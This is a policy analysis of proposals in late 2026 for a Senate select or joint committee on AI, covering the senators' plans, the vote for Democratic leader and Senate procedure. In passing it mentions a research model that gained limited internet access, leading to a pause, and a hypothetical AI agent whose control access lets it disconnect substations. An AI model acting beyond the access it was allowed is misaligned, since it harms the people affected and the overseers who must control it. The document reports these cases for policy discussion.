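Requiring a person to approve each important step would be less drastic. But a company would still comply if one employee clicked "approve" hundreds of times a day without understanding the steps. To prevent this, a regulator would have to check how long people spent on decisions and how often they refused approval.

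Congress could also limit how quickly models may improve, regardless of how much of the work AI does. This would most directly address the fear of losing control, but it needs a good measure of capability. OpenAI's leaders proposed similar limits on 30 November and suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Senators are unlikely to find a good measure by January if two of the companies that know these models best can't agree on one.

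The SAFE AI Act leaves the choice of limits to CAISI, which could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or keep a set level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A regulator can revise its rules as the technology changes, whereas Congress changes laws slowly if at all. The evaluators inside each company could see whether it was complying. But CAISI could also decline to set any limits, so a president who opposed regulation would not need to repeal the law to avoid them.

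Any American ban would also apply only to companies subject to US law. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Such an agreement would need a way to verify what happens inside foreign data centres, and inspecting research would be harder than counting chips. But a country has little to offer in a negotiation if it has set no limits at home.

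The SAFE AI Act's timetable may be its most serious flaw. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

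## What kind of select committee was proposed?

Hickenlooper told Schumer and Van Hollen that AI called for "more than just legislation" and proposed a select committee, which he covered in two sentences. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had proposed one ten weeks earlier in much more detail, though he also left much undecided.

### What Hickenlooper specified

In the text his office published, Senator John Hickenlooper describes the committee only by what it would do for the Senate and his party. It would have "the power and resources" to help senators keep pace with AI, and it "could complement" the work of other relevant committees. It would also keep constant attention on AI, which he expects to help Democrats win the public's trust.

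These are aims, and very different committees could serve them. Five senators with two borrowed aides and no power except to hold hearings would fit his description. So would 20 senators with 50 investigators and the right to send bills to the full Senate. Hickenlooper leaves open:

- how many senators would sit on the committee
- how the parties would divide the seats, and who would be chair
- which subjects would fall within its jurisdiction
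- whether it could issue subpoenas
- whether it could write bills, or report them to the full Senate
- how many staff it would have, and how much it could spend
- when it would start work and when it would end

Hickenlooper's vaguest word is "power", which could mean the ability to issue subpoenas, authority over bills, or just enough standing to get a chief executive to appear. "Complement" is slightly clearer, because a committee that took AI away from Commerce or Judiciary would not be complementing them. The word suggests that the existing committees would keep writing the bills, but he does not say so.

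Hickenlooper does not appear to have added detail to the proposal since. Targeted News Service carried announcements from his office on 24 November and 3 December, and both lead with the guardrails he wants Congress to pass. Gioino reported that three days before the letter, he told *Fortune* that "we need to look at" which fundamental safeguards to put in place. That seems to suit a committee that studies a problem before anyone drafts a law, although he already had bills of his own.

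Hickenlooper's suggestion is hard to judge because most of its likely benefits and drawbacks depend on details he left out. But a senator has good reason to keep an early proposal vague, since each detail gives some colleague a reason to object, starting with the chairs of existing committees.

### Gallego's September proposal

Gallego wrote to Thune and Schumer asking them to support a bipartisan select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress, in January 2027. Targeted News Service dates the letter to 9 September 2026, eight weeks before the election.

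A resignation at Anthropic prompted the letter. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that researcher Jacob Coxon had left the company and warned of an industry-wide rush to build AI systems that could improve themselves and, in turn, destroy humanity. According to Gallego's office, Evan Hubinger, a prominent Anthropic scientist, responded to Coxon's departure by writing that there was a more than 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity in the next decade and that the company had no plan to deal with the problem.

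Blog for Arizona's *Gallego Warns AI Could Become 'Monster on the Loose'* (2026), a post on a liberal politics site, quotes Hubinger slightly differently, as saying that the industry "earnestly believes" there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years. Gallego's office presents the figure as Hubinger's own estimate. Either way, the figure is a judgement, and it is higher than the 5 percent median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

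Gallego's argument does not depend on the figure. He wrote that AI's benefits and dangers both call for an urgent response, even while experts disagree about how likely the dangers are and how soon they might arrive. This is a better argument for a committee than for any particular law, because senators can start investigating before they agree on how large the danger is, but how strict a law should be depends a great deal on the answer.

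He also said more than Hickenlooper about AI's benefits. He credited AI with speeding up drug discovery and spreading expert knowledge, and cited an estimate that it could raise world GDP by as much as 7 percent, or nearly $7 trillion, over ten years.

Gallego wanted the committee to be bipartisan in both its membership and its leadership. It would have subpoena power and a duty to produce "actionable legislative recommendations". His office listed the work it would have to do:

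- hold hearings in response to national security concerns
- respond to AI's effects on workers and the economy
- assess the risks to children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections and critical infrastructure
- examine how much energy and infrastructure AI needs
- study how the United States could set safeguards and still lead in developing AI

The list is so broad that it barely limits the committee. It covers young workers' jobs and data centres' use of electricity, two of Hickenlooper's other concerns, and would overlap with the work of most of the Senate's large committees. Oddly, it does not mention AI systems that improve themselves, the danger that prompted the letter, so these would have to be covered under national security or safeguards.

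By November, Gallego was more direct about self-improvement. The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in a 24 November interview he called for a ban on AI that teaches itself and for safety checks before companies release new models. He also wanted an agreement with China and Russia modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

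Hickenlooper complained that several committees share technology issues, including one focused on jobs and another on taxes. He proposed a single select committee that he said could write laws within six months, which would be by early July 2027 if it started in early January. In September he had asked only for recommendations.

Gallego may have been speaking loosely, since no committee can make law by itself. But drafting bills is a much bigger job than recommending them, and it would take more away from the existing committees. A single committee would also probably save less time than he hopes, because the AI bills of 2024 got through their committees and stalled afterwards.

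On 29 September, Ben Ray Luján called for a slightly different kind of body. According to Keith, he wanted a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy. Such a panel could leave the drafting to other committees and try to stop them from contradicting one another.

### The two proposals side by side

The table compares Hickenlooper's letter with the September announcement from Gallego's office and his November interview.

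| Design choice | Hickenlooper | Gallego |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Not stated | Start of the next Congress |
| Main task | Help the Senate keep pace and keep a spotlight on AI | Produce legislative recommendations (September); write laws within six months (November) |
| Size | Not stated | Not stated |
| Party balance | Not stated | Bipartisan, but exact split not stated |
| Chair | Not stated | Bipartisan leadership, but form not stated |
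| Jurisdiction | AI, with no further detail | AI, with a long list of subjects |
| Subpoena power | Not stated | Yes |
| Power to report bills to the full Senate | Not stated | Not stated |
| Existing committees | It could complement them | One committee for issues that several now share (November) |
| Staff and budget | "Resources", with no figure | Not stated |
| End date | Not stated | Not stated |

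Hickenlooper does not mention Gallego's plan in his letter, so the right-hand column does not show what he wants. He might prefer a committee with a Democratic chair and majority, which would suit his hope of winning credit for the party.

In September, Democrats were in the minority and did not know whether they would remain so, so a promise to share the leadership protected them if they lost the election. They have since won a majority, and sharing the leadership would now mean giving up control they could otherwise expect to have from January.

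### Who would question a power company after an AI failure?

Suppose a power company is using an AI agent to manage its network in March 2027. The agent misreads a routine instruction and disconnects two substations, and 300,000 homes lose electricity for a day. The company blames the AI model's developer. The developer replies that the company gave the agent access to controls it should never have had.

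Without a select committee, several standing committees could claim the case. The Energy and Natural Resources Committee deals with the electricity grid, and the Homeland Security Committee deals with cyberattacks on essential services. The Commerce Committee could claim the case because it involves AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), a guide from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, notes that Commerce also oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The executives might have to answer much the same questions at three hearings. Or each committee might hear only one side, with the power company appearing before Energy and the developer before Commerce, and neither would have to answer the other.

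A select committee could hear from both companies together, but only if its jurisdiction covered both. If the founding resolution covered only companies that develop AI, the power company could argue that its maintenance practices were outside the committee's jurisdiction. Gallego's list includes critical infrastructure, which would probably defeat that argument. Hickenlooper's letter would leave the question of jurisdiction to whoever drafted the resolution.

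The senators would then want the agent's logs, the instructions that staff gave it and the developer's safety tests. Lawyers for both companies would advise them to hand over as little as possible, because customers might sue. Without *subpoena power*, the committee could only ask for these records. Members of Congress made several requests in summer 2026, after the hacking incidents involving AI agents. The Next Web, a technology news site, counted two letters from senators, three from House members and one committee's request for a briefing, but no hearings or subpoenas. A committee that can issue subpoenas may rarely need to, since companies tend to be more helpful when they know they can't refuse.

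Who controls the subpoenas matters almost as much. The chair of the Homeland Security Committee can issue them alone, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Ted Cruz was seeking the same power as chair of Commerce. A chair who can act alone will get the logs sooner, but could also use the power to embarrass a company for party advantage. The bipartisan leadership Gallego wants might require two signatures, which would make a subpoena look fairer but would also let either party block one to protect a company it liked.

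The same trade-off applies to the party balance. If an 11-member committee reflected the new Senate, it would have six Democrats and five Republicans, and the Democrats could win every vote without Republican support. They could finish a report on the blackout quickly, but Republicans could dismiss it as a Democratic document. On an evenly divided committee, neither party could act without at least one vote from the other. The committee might agree on less, but a bill based on its findings would have a better chance of getting 60 votes in the full Senate.

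The committee's size affects how well it can question witnesses. If each senator has five minutes, a committee of 20 needs an hour and 40 minutes for one round of questions, and a well-prepared executive can evade almost any senator's questions for five minutes. Eight senators could have 12 minutes each in roughly the same time, which is long enough to follow up an evasive answer. But a committee of eight would have fewer seats for members of Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, and those committees would be more likely to treat it as a rival.

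The choice of members could damage the committee's credibility before it met. House Democrats had this problem with their own commission on AI. In Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026), advocates for workers and consumers complained that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had appointed members with close ties to the technology industry. They cited the members' legislative records, personal investments and campaign donations. Senators who know the industry well may ask better questions about the substations. But if a senator owned shares in the developer, people who had lost power for a day would have reason to doubt the answers. Neither Hickenlooper nor Gallego's office proposed a rule on conflicts of interest.

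Staff would do most of the investigating. An agent's logs could run to millions of lines, and somebody has to work out whether it misunderstood an instruction or ignored one. That takes engineers as well as lawyers, and the engineers would need some knowledge of power grids. A committee that had to borrow aides from senators' offices would probably end up relying on the two companies' own explanations. The "resources" Hickenlooper mentions could matter most for staffing, but only if they include a budget.

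Hickenlooper's word "spotlight" suggests public hearings, and Hickok and Rotenberg would insist on them. In the blackout case, senators would need to hear some evidence in private, because a public account of how the agent reached the substation controls might help someone do it again on purpose. The rest could be public, including who approved the agent's access and when the developer learned of the failure. Someone would have to decide which evidence to hear in private, and if the committee left that to the companies, they would have an incentive to call anything embarrassing a security risk.

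Suppose the senators conclude that an AI agent should need a person's approval to disconnect a substation, and that developers should have to report such failures within 72 hours. The approval rule is about electricity, so it would naturally go to the Energy Committee, while the reporting rule is about AI companies and would go to Commerce. If senators also wanted to make it easier for households to sue, the Judiciary Committee would have a claim to that part.

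A select committee with authority to report bills could put all three parts into one bill and send it to the full Senate. A committee limited to recommendations would have to send its report to the three standing committees, any of which could rewrite or ignore its part. This is the practical difference between what Gallego asked for in September and what he described in November. Giella reported that Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee, also planned to strengthen oversight by existing committees.

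The power to make recommendations may be more useful than it sounds, because any senator can introduce a bill. Members of the select committee could turn their report into one the next day, and if some of them also sat on Energy, Commerce and Judiciary, they could argue for it there. This route would be slower than reporting a bill directly, and it would depend on those committees' three chairs, who might resent being told what to do.

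The *end date* would matter most if the blackout came late in the committee's term. If the committee were due to close when the Congress ended in January 2029 and the blackout happened in November 2028, the companies could delay for two months until the investigators left. A permanent committee would not have this problem, and its staff could check a year later whether the power company had changed anything. But a deadline like Gallego's six months would make it harder for senators to put off an awkward conclusion, though Hickenlooper's "constant" spotlight seems to require a committee that lasts much longer.

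## How did other senators respond, and what happened next?

Van Hollen answered Hickenlooper in writing and proposed a joint committee instead of a select one. Schumer's office promised an AI agenda for January but did not mention a committee. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wanted to know what the committee would cover, and Ted Cruz objected to taking AI away from the committees that already deal with it.

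### Van Hollen's reply

At his news conference on 19 November, Van Hollen argued that the Senate's rules were too slow for the risks of AI. "We need a Senate that's equal to the AI age," he said, according to Popli. Three days later, he told Hickenlooper in a three-page letter that as majority leader he would pass bipartisan AI bills, set up a bipartisan joint committee and have the existing committees do more oversight.

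Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen's AI Plan for Running the Senate Names Power Bills* (2026) quotes much of the letter. The table compares that letter with Hickenlooper's.

| Hickenlooper, 19 November | Van Hollen, 22 November |
|---|---|
| A "day-one plan" | Move bipartisan bills "immediately" and work to enact "basic safety measures" in the first 100 days |
| Support for third-party evaluation | Mandatory, independent evaluation of leading companies' models and practices |
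| "Clear rules of the road" for AI companies | Liability for released products and for risks from internal development |
| Measures against national security threats such as cyberattacks and biological risks | Stronger export controls |
| Concern about energy bills, but no remedy | Legislation to protect families and small businesses from higher bills due to data centres |
| Consider banning recursive self-improvement | Have the joint committee "urgently examine" a ban |
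| Consider a Senate select committee | Create a joint committee with the House |

Van Hollen went further than Hickenlooper on testing and liability. Hickenlooper wanted policies that support outside evaluators, while Van Hollen would require companies to use them. Van Hollen would also hold developers responsible for models they never intend to release. A rule that applied only at release would miss those models, and some of the worrying incidents of 2026 happened before release. OpenAI's September pause, for example, came after a research model gained limited internet access.

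His answer on national security was weaker. Export controls can keep advanced chips from foreign buyers, but they do little to stop a criminal from using an American model to break into a hospital's computers. Mandatory evaluation might help prevent such attacks, depending on what the evaluators had to test.

Van Hollen wrote only that senators "should work to" pass basic safety measures in the first 100 days of the new Congress, which run to mid-April 2027. He offered no bill text, cost estimate or penalties. The AI bills with the best bipartisan record are the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act, both about chatbots. The Senate could pass both by April without setting any rules for frontier models. Mandatory evaluation would require a much harder agreement, the kind that Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had failed to reach in September.

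Van Hollen also complained about how the Senate treats bills that both parties support. "One person should not have the power to stop it," he wrote, citing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop large online platforms from favouring their own products over their rivals'. Bot Mutiny notes that the bill was not part of his AI plan, but it was a pointed choice because Schumer, then majority leader, never brought it to a vote after the Judiciary Committee approved a version 16 to 6 in January 2022. Its sponsors thought they had the 60 votes they needed, but Schumer doubted it.

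This complaint addresses the Senate's slowness more directly than a new committee would. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Van Hollen also wanted to adjust how the filibuster works. Senators use the filibuster to block a bill by refusing to end debate, and it is the reason for the 60-vote threshold. Changing it could help AI legislation more than either kind of committee, but it would affect nearly everything else the Senate does, so senators would not decide it on the merits of AI policy.

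### Why a joint committee?

According to Giella, Van Hollen reasoned that AI affects every standing committee in the Senate. He hoped a joint committee would hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan legislation.

Including the House would let committee members find out early what each chamber would accept. A Senate committee can spend a year on a bill that the House then ignores, as the House did with the first DEFIANCE Act. But both chambers would have to agree to create a joint committee, and House committee chairs could then raise the same objections as their Senate counterparts. Democrats will control both chambers in January, which makes agreement easier than it would have been this year.

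Van Hollen had some outside support for the idea. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, proposes a committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*. The center calls the threat "time-sensitive", but such a committee could be slow. Schumer's forums and roadmap took 13 months. A joint committee that started in January 2027 and took as long would finish in February 2028, a month before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

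Reports differ on Van Hollen's position on recursive self-improvement. Giella wrote that Van Hollen thought key legislation should prohibit it, while Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that the joint committee "should urgently examine whether to prohibit" it. A direct quotation is better evidence than a paraphrase, so Van Hollen, like Hickenlooper, was probably open to a ban but not committed to one. Two days later, Ruben Gallego called for an outright ban.

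Van Hollen also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, according to Giella. From the 1970s until 1995, the office wrote reports on technical subjects for congressional committees, under a board of six senators and six representatives split evenly between the parties. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) blames the Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich for closing the office and argues that Congress should rebuild it. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it, so reviving it would mainly require funding.

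A revived office could provide much of the expertise that Hickenlooper wanted from a select committee. It could advise Commerce, Judiciary and every other committee without taking bills from them, so their chairs would have little reason to resist it. But it could not question executives in public or compel companies to hand over documents. The old office's major studies often took more than a year, which would be too slow for AI models that change every few months. A new office would have to write shorter reports and update them often.

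### What did Schumer say?

A spokesperson for Schumer told Giella on 23 November that Schumer had been working for months with incoming Democratic committee chairs and other members on an AI agenda that would "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson said Senate Democrats were working on "comprehensive legislation" to address the risks to national security, workers and consumers while keeping the United States at the forefront of innovation.

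This broadly answers Hickenlooper's main request, since an agenda that is ready in January is close to a day-one plan. But the spokesperson did not name a bill, and "comprehensive legislation" could mean a licensing system or something much milder. Van Hollen was more specific, so a voter or an undecided senator could more easily hold him to what he said.

Schumer does not appear to have responded to the calls for a select committee, although Gallego had written to him about one in September. Keith reported that Ben Ray Luján had also called for one that month.

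The spokesperson's statement hints at Schumer's view. He was preparing his agenda with the incoming chairs, who had the most to lose from a new committee. If he had planned to take jurisdiction over AI away from them, he probably would not have asked them to help write the agenda. But he could still have accepted a committee that only held hearings and investigated, so the statement wasn't a refusal.

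He also had little reason to take a side before the vote. He had said on X that he had the votes to remain leader. Supporting the committee would have annoyed some of the chairs, and rejecting it would have annoyed the senators who had proposed it. At least two of those senators had not endorsed anyone when they wrote.

### Wyden's question and Cruz's objection

The day after Hickenlooper sent his letter, the Associated Press reported the first reactions from colleagues. Wyden asked what subjects the committee would cover, and some incoming chairs feared it would complicate their work. Cruz said that moving the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense".

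Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, which deals with taxes, trade and Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. His question is hard to answer. If the new committee covered every use of AI, it could take up issues that Finance would also have a claim to, such as private insurers using AI to refuse treatment to Medicare patients, tariffs on AI chips, and any tax on companies that replace workers with AI. If it covered only the companies that build AI models, it would have to ignore many of the ways AI affects people.

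Wyden asked a reasonable question and should not count as an opponent. He has proposed laws on automated decision-making since 2019, so he already agrees that Congress should act.

The incoming chairs have an interest in keeping control of AI legislation. Their influence depends largely on which bills come to their committees, and many senators wait years to become chair. They also have a practical reason for concern, because they had been helping Schumer prepare an agenda for January, and a new committee might want to start over just as they were ready to act.

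Cruz has mixed motives too. As chairman of the Commerce Committee, he has been a central figure in nearly every Senate negotiation on AI since 2025. But he will lose the chair in January whatever happens to Hickenlooper's idea, so a Democrat would lose more than he would if AI moved to another committee. His point also has some merit, whatever his motives. Commerce has staff who have worked on AI bills for years, while a select committee would spend its first months hiring. Democrats will need Republican votes for most AI legislation, and Cruz has already shown that he can stop a bill he dislikes.

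However, Hickenlooper wanted the committee to complement the existing ones, according to the text from his office, so Cruz was objecting to something Hickenlooper had not proposed. Cruz's objection applies much better to Gallego's later idea of a single committee that would write AI laws within six months.

### Could the committee complement the others?

Hickenlooper's plan for the select committee to "complement" existing committees would address the fear of losing bills, provided those committees still wrote them. Other concerns about complications would remain. Senators already sit on several committees and often have two hearings at the same time. A company facing similar requests from two committees could play them off against each other or give both the same uninformative documents.

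Delay would be a more serious problem. Suppose the Commerce Committee had a bill on testing ready in March 2027, and the select committee expected to finish its own study of testing in September. Senators who disliked the bill could argue for waiting, and some who liked it might agree. Hickenlooper's main complaint is that the Senate is too slow, and this would make it slower. Van Hollen's plan reduces this risk by moving bipartisan bills at once and leaving harder questions, such as a ban on self-improvement, to the joint committee.

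Existing committees are already paying attention to AI. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' plans for investigations once Democrats take control on 3 January. The subjects include AI companies, data centres, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House. On 23 November, for example, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department, after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Ten days later, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls.

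Cruz could cite this evidence to argue that the committees can already investigate, as the Banking Committee did with Huang under a Republican majority. Luján and Van Hollen could cite it to argue that so many separate inquiries need coordination. An investigation of Nvidia alone could involve export controls, smuggling, espionage and the conduct of a cabinet department, and no single Senate committee covers all of these.

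But the chairs could coordinate without a new committee. The majority leader could ask them to meet every two weeks, agree on who will question which company, and share what they learn. This would cost almost nothing and could begin on the first day. It would depend on the chairs' goodwill, though, and wouldn't provide the public "spotlight" Hickenlooper wants.

The objection is therefore strong against a committee that would take over AI legislation but fairly weak against one with a narrow task. Hickenlooper could address much of it by giving Wyden a short list of subjects for the committee. For example, the committee might investigate serious AI incidents and automated AI research, and leave insurance, taxes and chatbots alone. It could also promise not to delay other committees' bills.

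This would also make the committee weaker. Hickenlooper wants it to have "power", but most of the powers that would make it effective would also make it a more serious rival to existing committees. A committee that threatens nobody's jurisdiction would be easier to create but also easier to ignore. Subpoena power is a partial exception, because demanding a company's records takes nothing from Commerce or Finance. A narrow committee that can issue subpoenas would probably be the best answer to both Wyden and Hickenlooper, if the chairs would accept it.

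### The vote on 1 December

Schumer mostly campaigned in private conversations with senators while Van Hollen made his case in public, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Democrats met behind closed doors on 1 December and re-elected Schumer as leader by 38 votes to 12 in a secret ballot.

Those figures add up to only 50 votes in a caucus of 56, and ABC News could not say whether the other six senators were absent or abstained. Even if all six had supported Van Hollen, he would have lost by 20 votes.

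Van Hollen still did better than his public support suggested. Only six senators and senators-elect had said they would vote for him, so even counting his own vote, at least five others must have supported him without saying so publicly. His claim in November to have "more than 10" senators on his side seems to have been true.

A senator could easily have liked Van Hollen's plan for a joint committee on AI and still voted for Schumer, so the result doesn't show how much support the plan had. MPR News reported that the two men agreed on most issues. Some Democrats wanted a younger leader, or more chances to rise in a caucus that Schumer had led for a decade. Schumer's allies pointed to the election victories and his experience of dealing with Trump.

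Hickenlooper does not appear to have disclosed his vote, and the rules did not require him to, so it is impossible to say whether Van Hollen's fuller answer won him over. MPR News reported that some senators withheld public support for Schumer while they negotiated for committee assignments or leadership posts. There is no sign that Hickenlooper was one of them, but outsiders would not know about any private promise Schumer made to him about AI.

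### After the vote

Schumer and Van Hollen held a joint press conference after the vote to show that the party was united. Neither mentioned AI in the remarks ABC News reported. Schumer said people wanted "real economic change" and that the party's programme would have "a mid-American flavor", thanks to new senators from Republican-leaning states. Van Hollen promised to work with him on "a populist agenda".

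AI could still fit into such an agenda. Electricity bills and young people's jobs are economic issues, and Democrats can explain both to voters who know nothing about frontier models. Safety testing and recursive self-improvement would be harder to include. Hickenlooper had listed AI safety as a priority equal to affordability, but a caucus that concentrates on the cost of living might do much more about data centres than about catastrophic risk.

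Van Hollen also said the caucus agreed on the need to change "how business is done" in the Capitol and that the changes would come. He did not say what would change, but he may have meant his complaint that one person can stop a popular bill.

Trump told reporters that Schumer "deserves it", although the week before he had said it would be "very hard" to work with Schumer. Schumer will probably need the president's signature for any AI law, so friendlier relations would help, but one polite remark is weak evidence that relations have improved.

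On 3 December Schumer named his leadership team (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026). Several members have their own AI bills. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who wrote the CHATBOT Act with Cruz, will be majority whip, the senator who counts votes and tries to keep the party together. Mark Warner, who tried in September to create an AI Safety Board, remains vice chair of the conference. Bernie Sanders, who wants to outlaw superintelligence, remains chair of outreach. Stanton reported that Sanders was the only member of the team who had publicly confirmed voting against Schumer.

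Warner and Sanders have held their posts since 2017, so Schumer was not rewarding them for their work on AI. But he will hear strong and very different views on AI from them. If he wants one agenda that the whole caucus can support, some senators will not get everything they want.

Gallego was still arguing for a select committee on 24 November, but Hickenlooper pressed for guardrails in his videos of 24 November and 3 December. No senator appears to have said anything new about the committee between the leadership vote and 6 December.

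On that day, Schumer told *The New York Times* that he would not seek re-election in 2028 because it was "time to pass the torch", according to PBS News' *Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer won't seek reelection in 2028* (2026). His term ends in January 2029, at the same time as the new Congress. He can therefore remain leader throughout the two-year "audition" that Hickenlooper described, but a later leader would have to decide whether to renew any select committee due to end with that Congress.

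Schumer may want to finish the AI legislation he failed to pass in 2024, and he no longer has to worry about reelection in New York. But committee chairs who expect to outlast him have less reason to give up jurisdiction when he asks. Van Hollen could also run for leader again and revive his plan for a joint committee.

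## How could the Senate create the committee, and with what powers?

The Senate can create a select committee by adopting a simple resolution, a measure that deals with one chamber's internal affairs. Schumer can't create the committee on his own, but the resolution doesn't need the House's approval. Trump can't veto it either, though he could veto an AI law.

Republicans can filibuster the resolution. Its wording is important because a select committee starts with few powers beyond those the resolution gives it.

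### From draft to first hearing

Any senator can write and submit the resolution. Drafters could use earlier resolutions as models, because the Senate has published the founding resolutions of its special investigatory committees since Watergate in one volume. They could call the committee "select" or "special", since there is no practical difference according to *Committees*, a chapter of the Senate's manual of precedents.

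The resolution might then go to committee. The Rules and Administration Committee handles resolutions that spend money from the contingent fund, which pays the Senate's own expenses. But if a resolution concerns another standing committee's subject, that committee reviews it first. For AI this would probably be Commerce. The new committee could become a rival to Commerce, whose chair could choose never to hold a vote on the resolution.

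Schumer could avoid this by asking for unanimous consent to adopt the resolution at once. If anyone objected, the resolution would wait a day, and he could then move to take it up. Opponents can filibuster both that motion and the resolution itself, so he might need to win two cloture votes. For each, 16 senators sign a petition, the vote comes two session days later, and up to 30 hours of debate can follow. Opponents could use up more than a week of floor time before the committee had any members.

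After debate ends, the Senate can adopt the resolution by a simple majority. The resolution determines who picks the committee's members. Many past resolutions left the choice to the president of the Senate, who is the vice president and currently a Republican. Democrats would probably want the party leaders to choose instead.

The Senate's rules bar a senator from chairing more than one committee, including select committees. An incoming chair who worried about losing AI bills to the new committee therefore couldn't chair both.

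Finally, the committee would need funding. The Senate usually funds its committees in two-year periods that start in March. LegiList's *Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* shows that the Senate adopted the current funding resolution by unanimous consent on 27 February 2025. That funding runs out at the end of February 2027. The next funding resolution would be a natural place for the AI committee's budget, and the founding resolution could provide a smaller sum until then.

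### Could Democrats find 60 votes?

Democrats will have enough votes to adopt the resolution but, as with most bills, not enough to end debate on it.

The table shows how many Republican votes Democrats would need if all 100 senators voted. The last column shows the number needed if three members of the Democratic caucus, perhaps incoming committee chairs, voted against the plan.

| Route | Requirement | Republicans needed with all 56 Democrats | Republicans needed with 53 Democrats |
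|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | No senator objects | All 44 must let it pass | All 44, and the three Democrats must not object |
| Ordinary resolution | 60 votes for cloture, then a majority | 4 | 7 |
| Resolution that amends the Senate's standing rules | Two-thirds of those voting for cloture, then a majority | 11 | 14 |
| New precedent that a majority can end debate | 51 votes | None | None |

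The Senate could create the committee most quickly by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz has already objected to moving AI away from existing committees. He might accept a select committee that left AI bills with those committees, but any other senator could still object.

Winning four Republican votes looks achievable. Josh Hawley and Todd Young have both worked with Democrats on AI bills, although neither appears to have endorsed a select committee. Democrats would need another Republican vote for each member of their own caucus who opposed the plan. Ben Ray Luján, who proposed a bipartisan select committee in September, will be vice chair of outreach on the Senate Democratic leadership team, so the idea has at least one supporter close to Schumer.

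Democrats could avoid the 60-vote requirement with the "nuclear option", in which a simple majority sets a new precedent for how the Senate applies its rules. Mesa (2026) reported in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that Schumer has refused to commit himself on the filibuster since the election. The nuclear option would be a strange way to create this committee, because it would anger the Republicans whose votes Democrats need for AI laws, and any bill they passed would still face Trump's veto.

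Oregon Democrat Jeff Merkley and Montana Republican Steve Daines have a milder plan. It would keep the 60-vote threshold, cut debate after a successful cloture vote from 30 hours to 12, and let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority. It would save some floor time, but according to Mesa it needs 67 votes, more than the AI committee would.

If all of this failed, the Commerce Committee could set up an AI subcommittee without a vote of the full Senate. The subcommittee could issue subpoenas, but it could investigate only subjects within Commerce's jurisdiction and couldn't send bills directly to the full Senate.

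### Could the resolution that organises the Senate create it?

At the start of each Congress, the Senate adopts resolutions that assign senators to committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing Senate Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* explains that the parties first agree on their own lists and that the Senate then approves them, a step it has long taken by unanimous consent.

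These organising resolutions could also create an AI committee if no senator objected, or if 60 senators voted to end debate. This route would appeal to a leader who wanted a plan for day one, because both parties want their committee seats and so have a reason to let the resolutions pass.

But Democrats would be taking a risk, because under the Senate's rules, committee members from the last Congress stay in place until the Senate appoints their successors. If Republicans blocked the package over the AI committee, Cruz could remain chairman of Commerce in the meantime. In 2021, a dispute over the filibuster left Republicans chairing committees for two weeks after Democrats took control of the Senate.

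A resolution that only assigns senators to committees is "privileged", so senators can bring it up at almost any time. Opponents could argue that a resolution that also creates a committee is not privileged.

Schumer could instead negotiate the AI committee during the organising talks, when he and the Republican leader have to settle how many committee seats each party gets. Republicans might accept the AI committee in return for an equal say over its subpoenas. The Senate could then create it in a separate resolution, so that a late objection would not delay every other committee.

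### Hearings and sworn testimony

The committee could hold hearings as soon as it had members and a mandate. The Senate's rules on hearings apply to "each committee", which includes select committees, according to a note in a Senate manual. The committee would normally have to announce a hearing a week in advance. Republicans on it could insist on at least one day of witnesses they chose, so Democrats could not limit the testimony to critics of the industry.

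Hearings are open by default, but a majority of the members can vote to close one for specific reasons, such as to protect national security or certain trade secrets. A request from an AI company would not be enough to close a hearing.

A deposition lets investigators question a witness under oath, outside a hearing and usually in private. It suits technical subjects because a lawyer and an engineer can spend a day questioning a witness about an AI agent's logs, while a senator at a hearing may have five minutes. The founding resolution should explicitly authorize staff to take depositions. Otherwise a witness could dispute the staff's authority, and senators would have to do the questioning themselves.

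### Subpoenas and how to enforce them

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the courts accept that Congress can investigate and issue subpoenas for a valid legislative purpose. Considering a possible AI law would easily qualify. But the Senate's general rule on subpoenas covers only standing committees, so the resolution creating a select committee has to grant it subpoena power.

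Companies often comply to avoid bad publicity. If one refused, the committee would have to go back to the full Senate, which has two main options.

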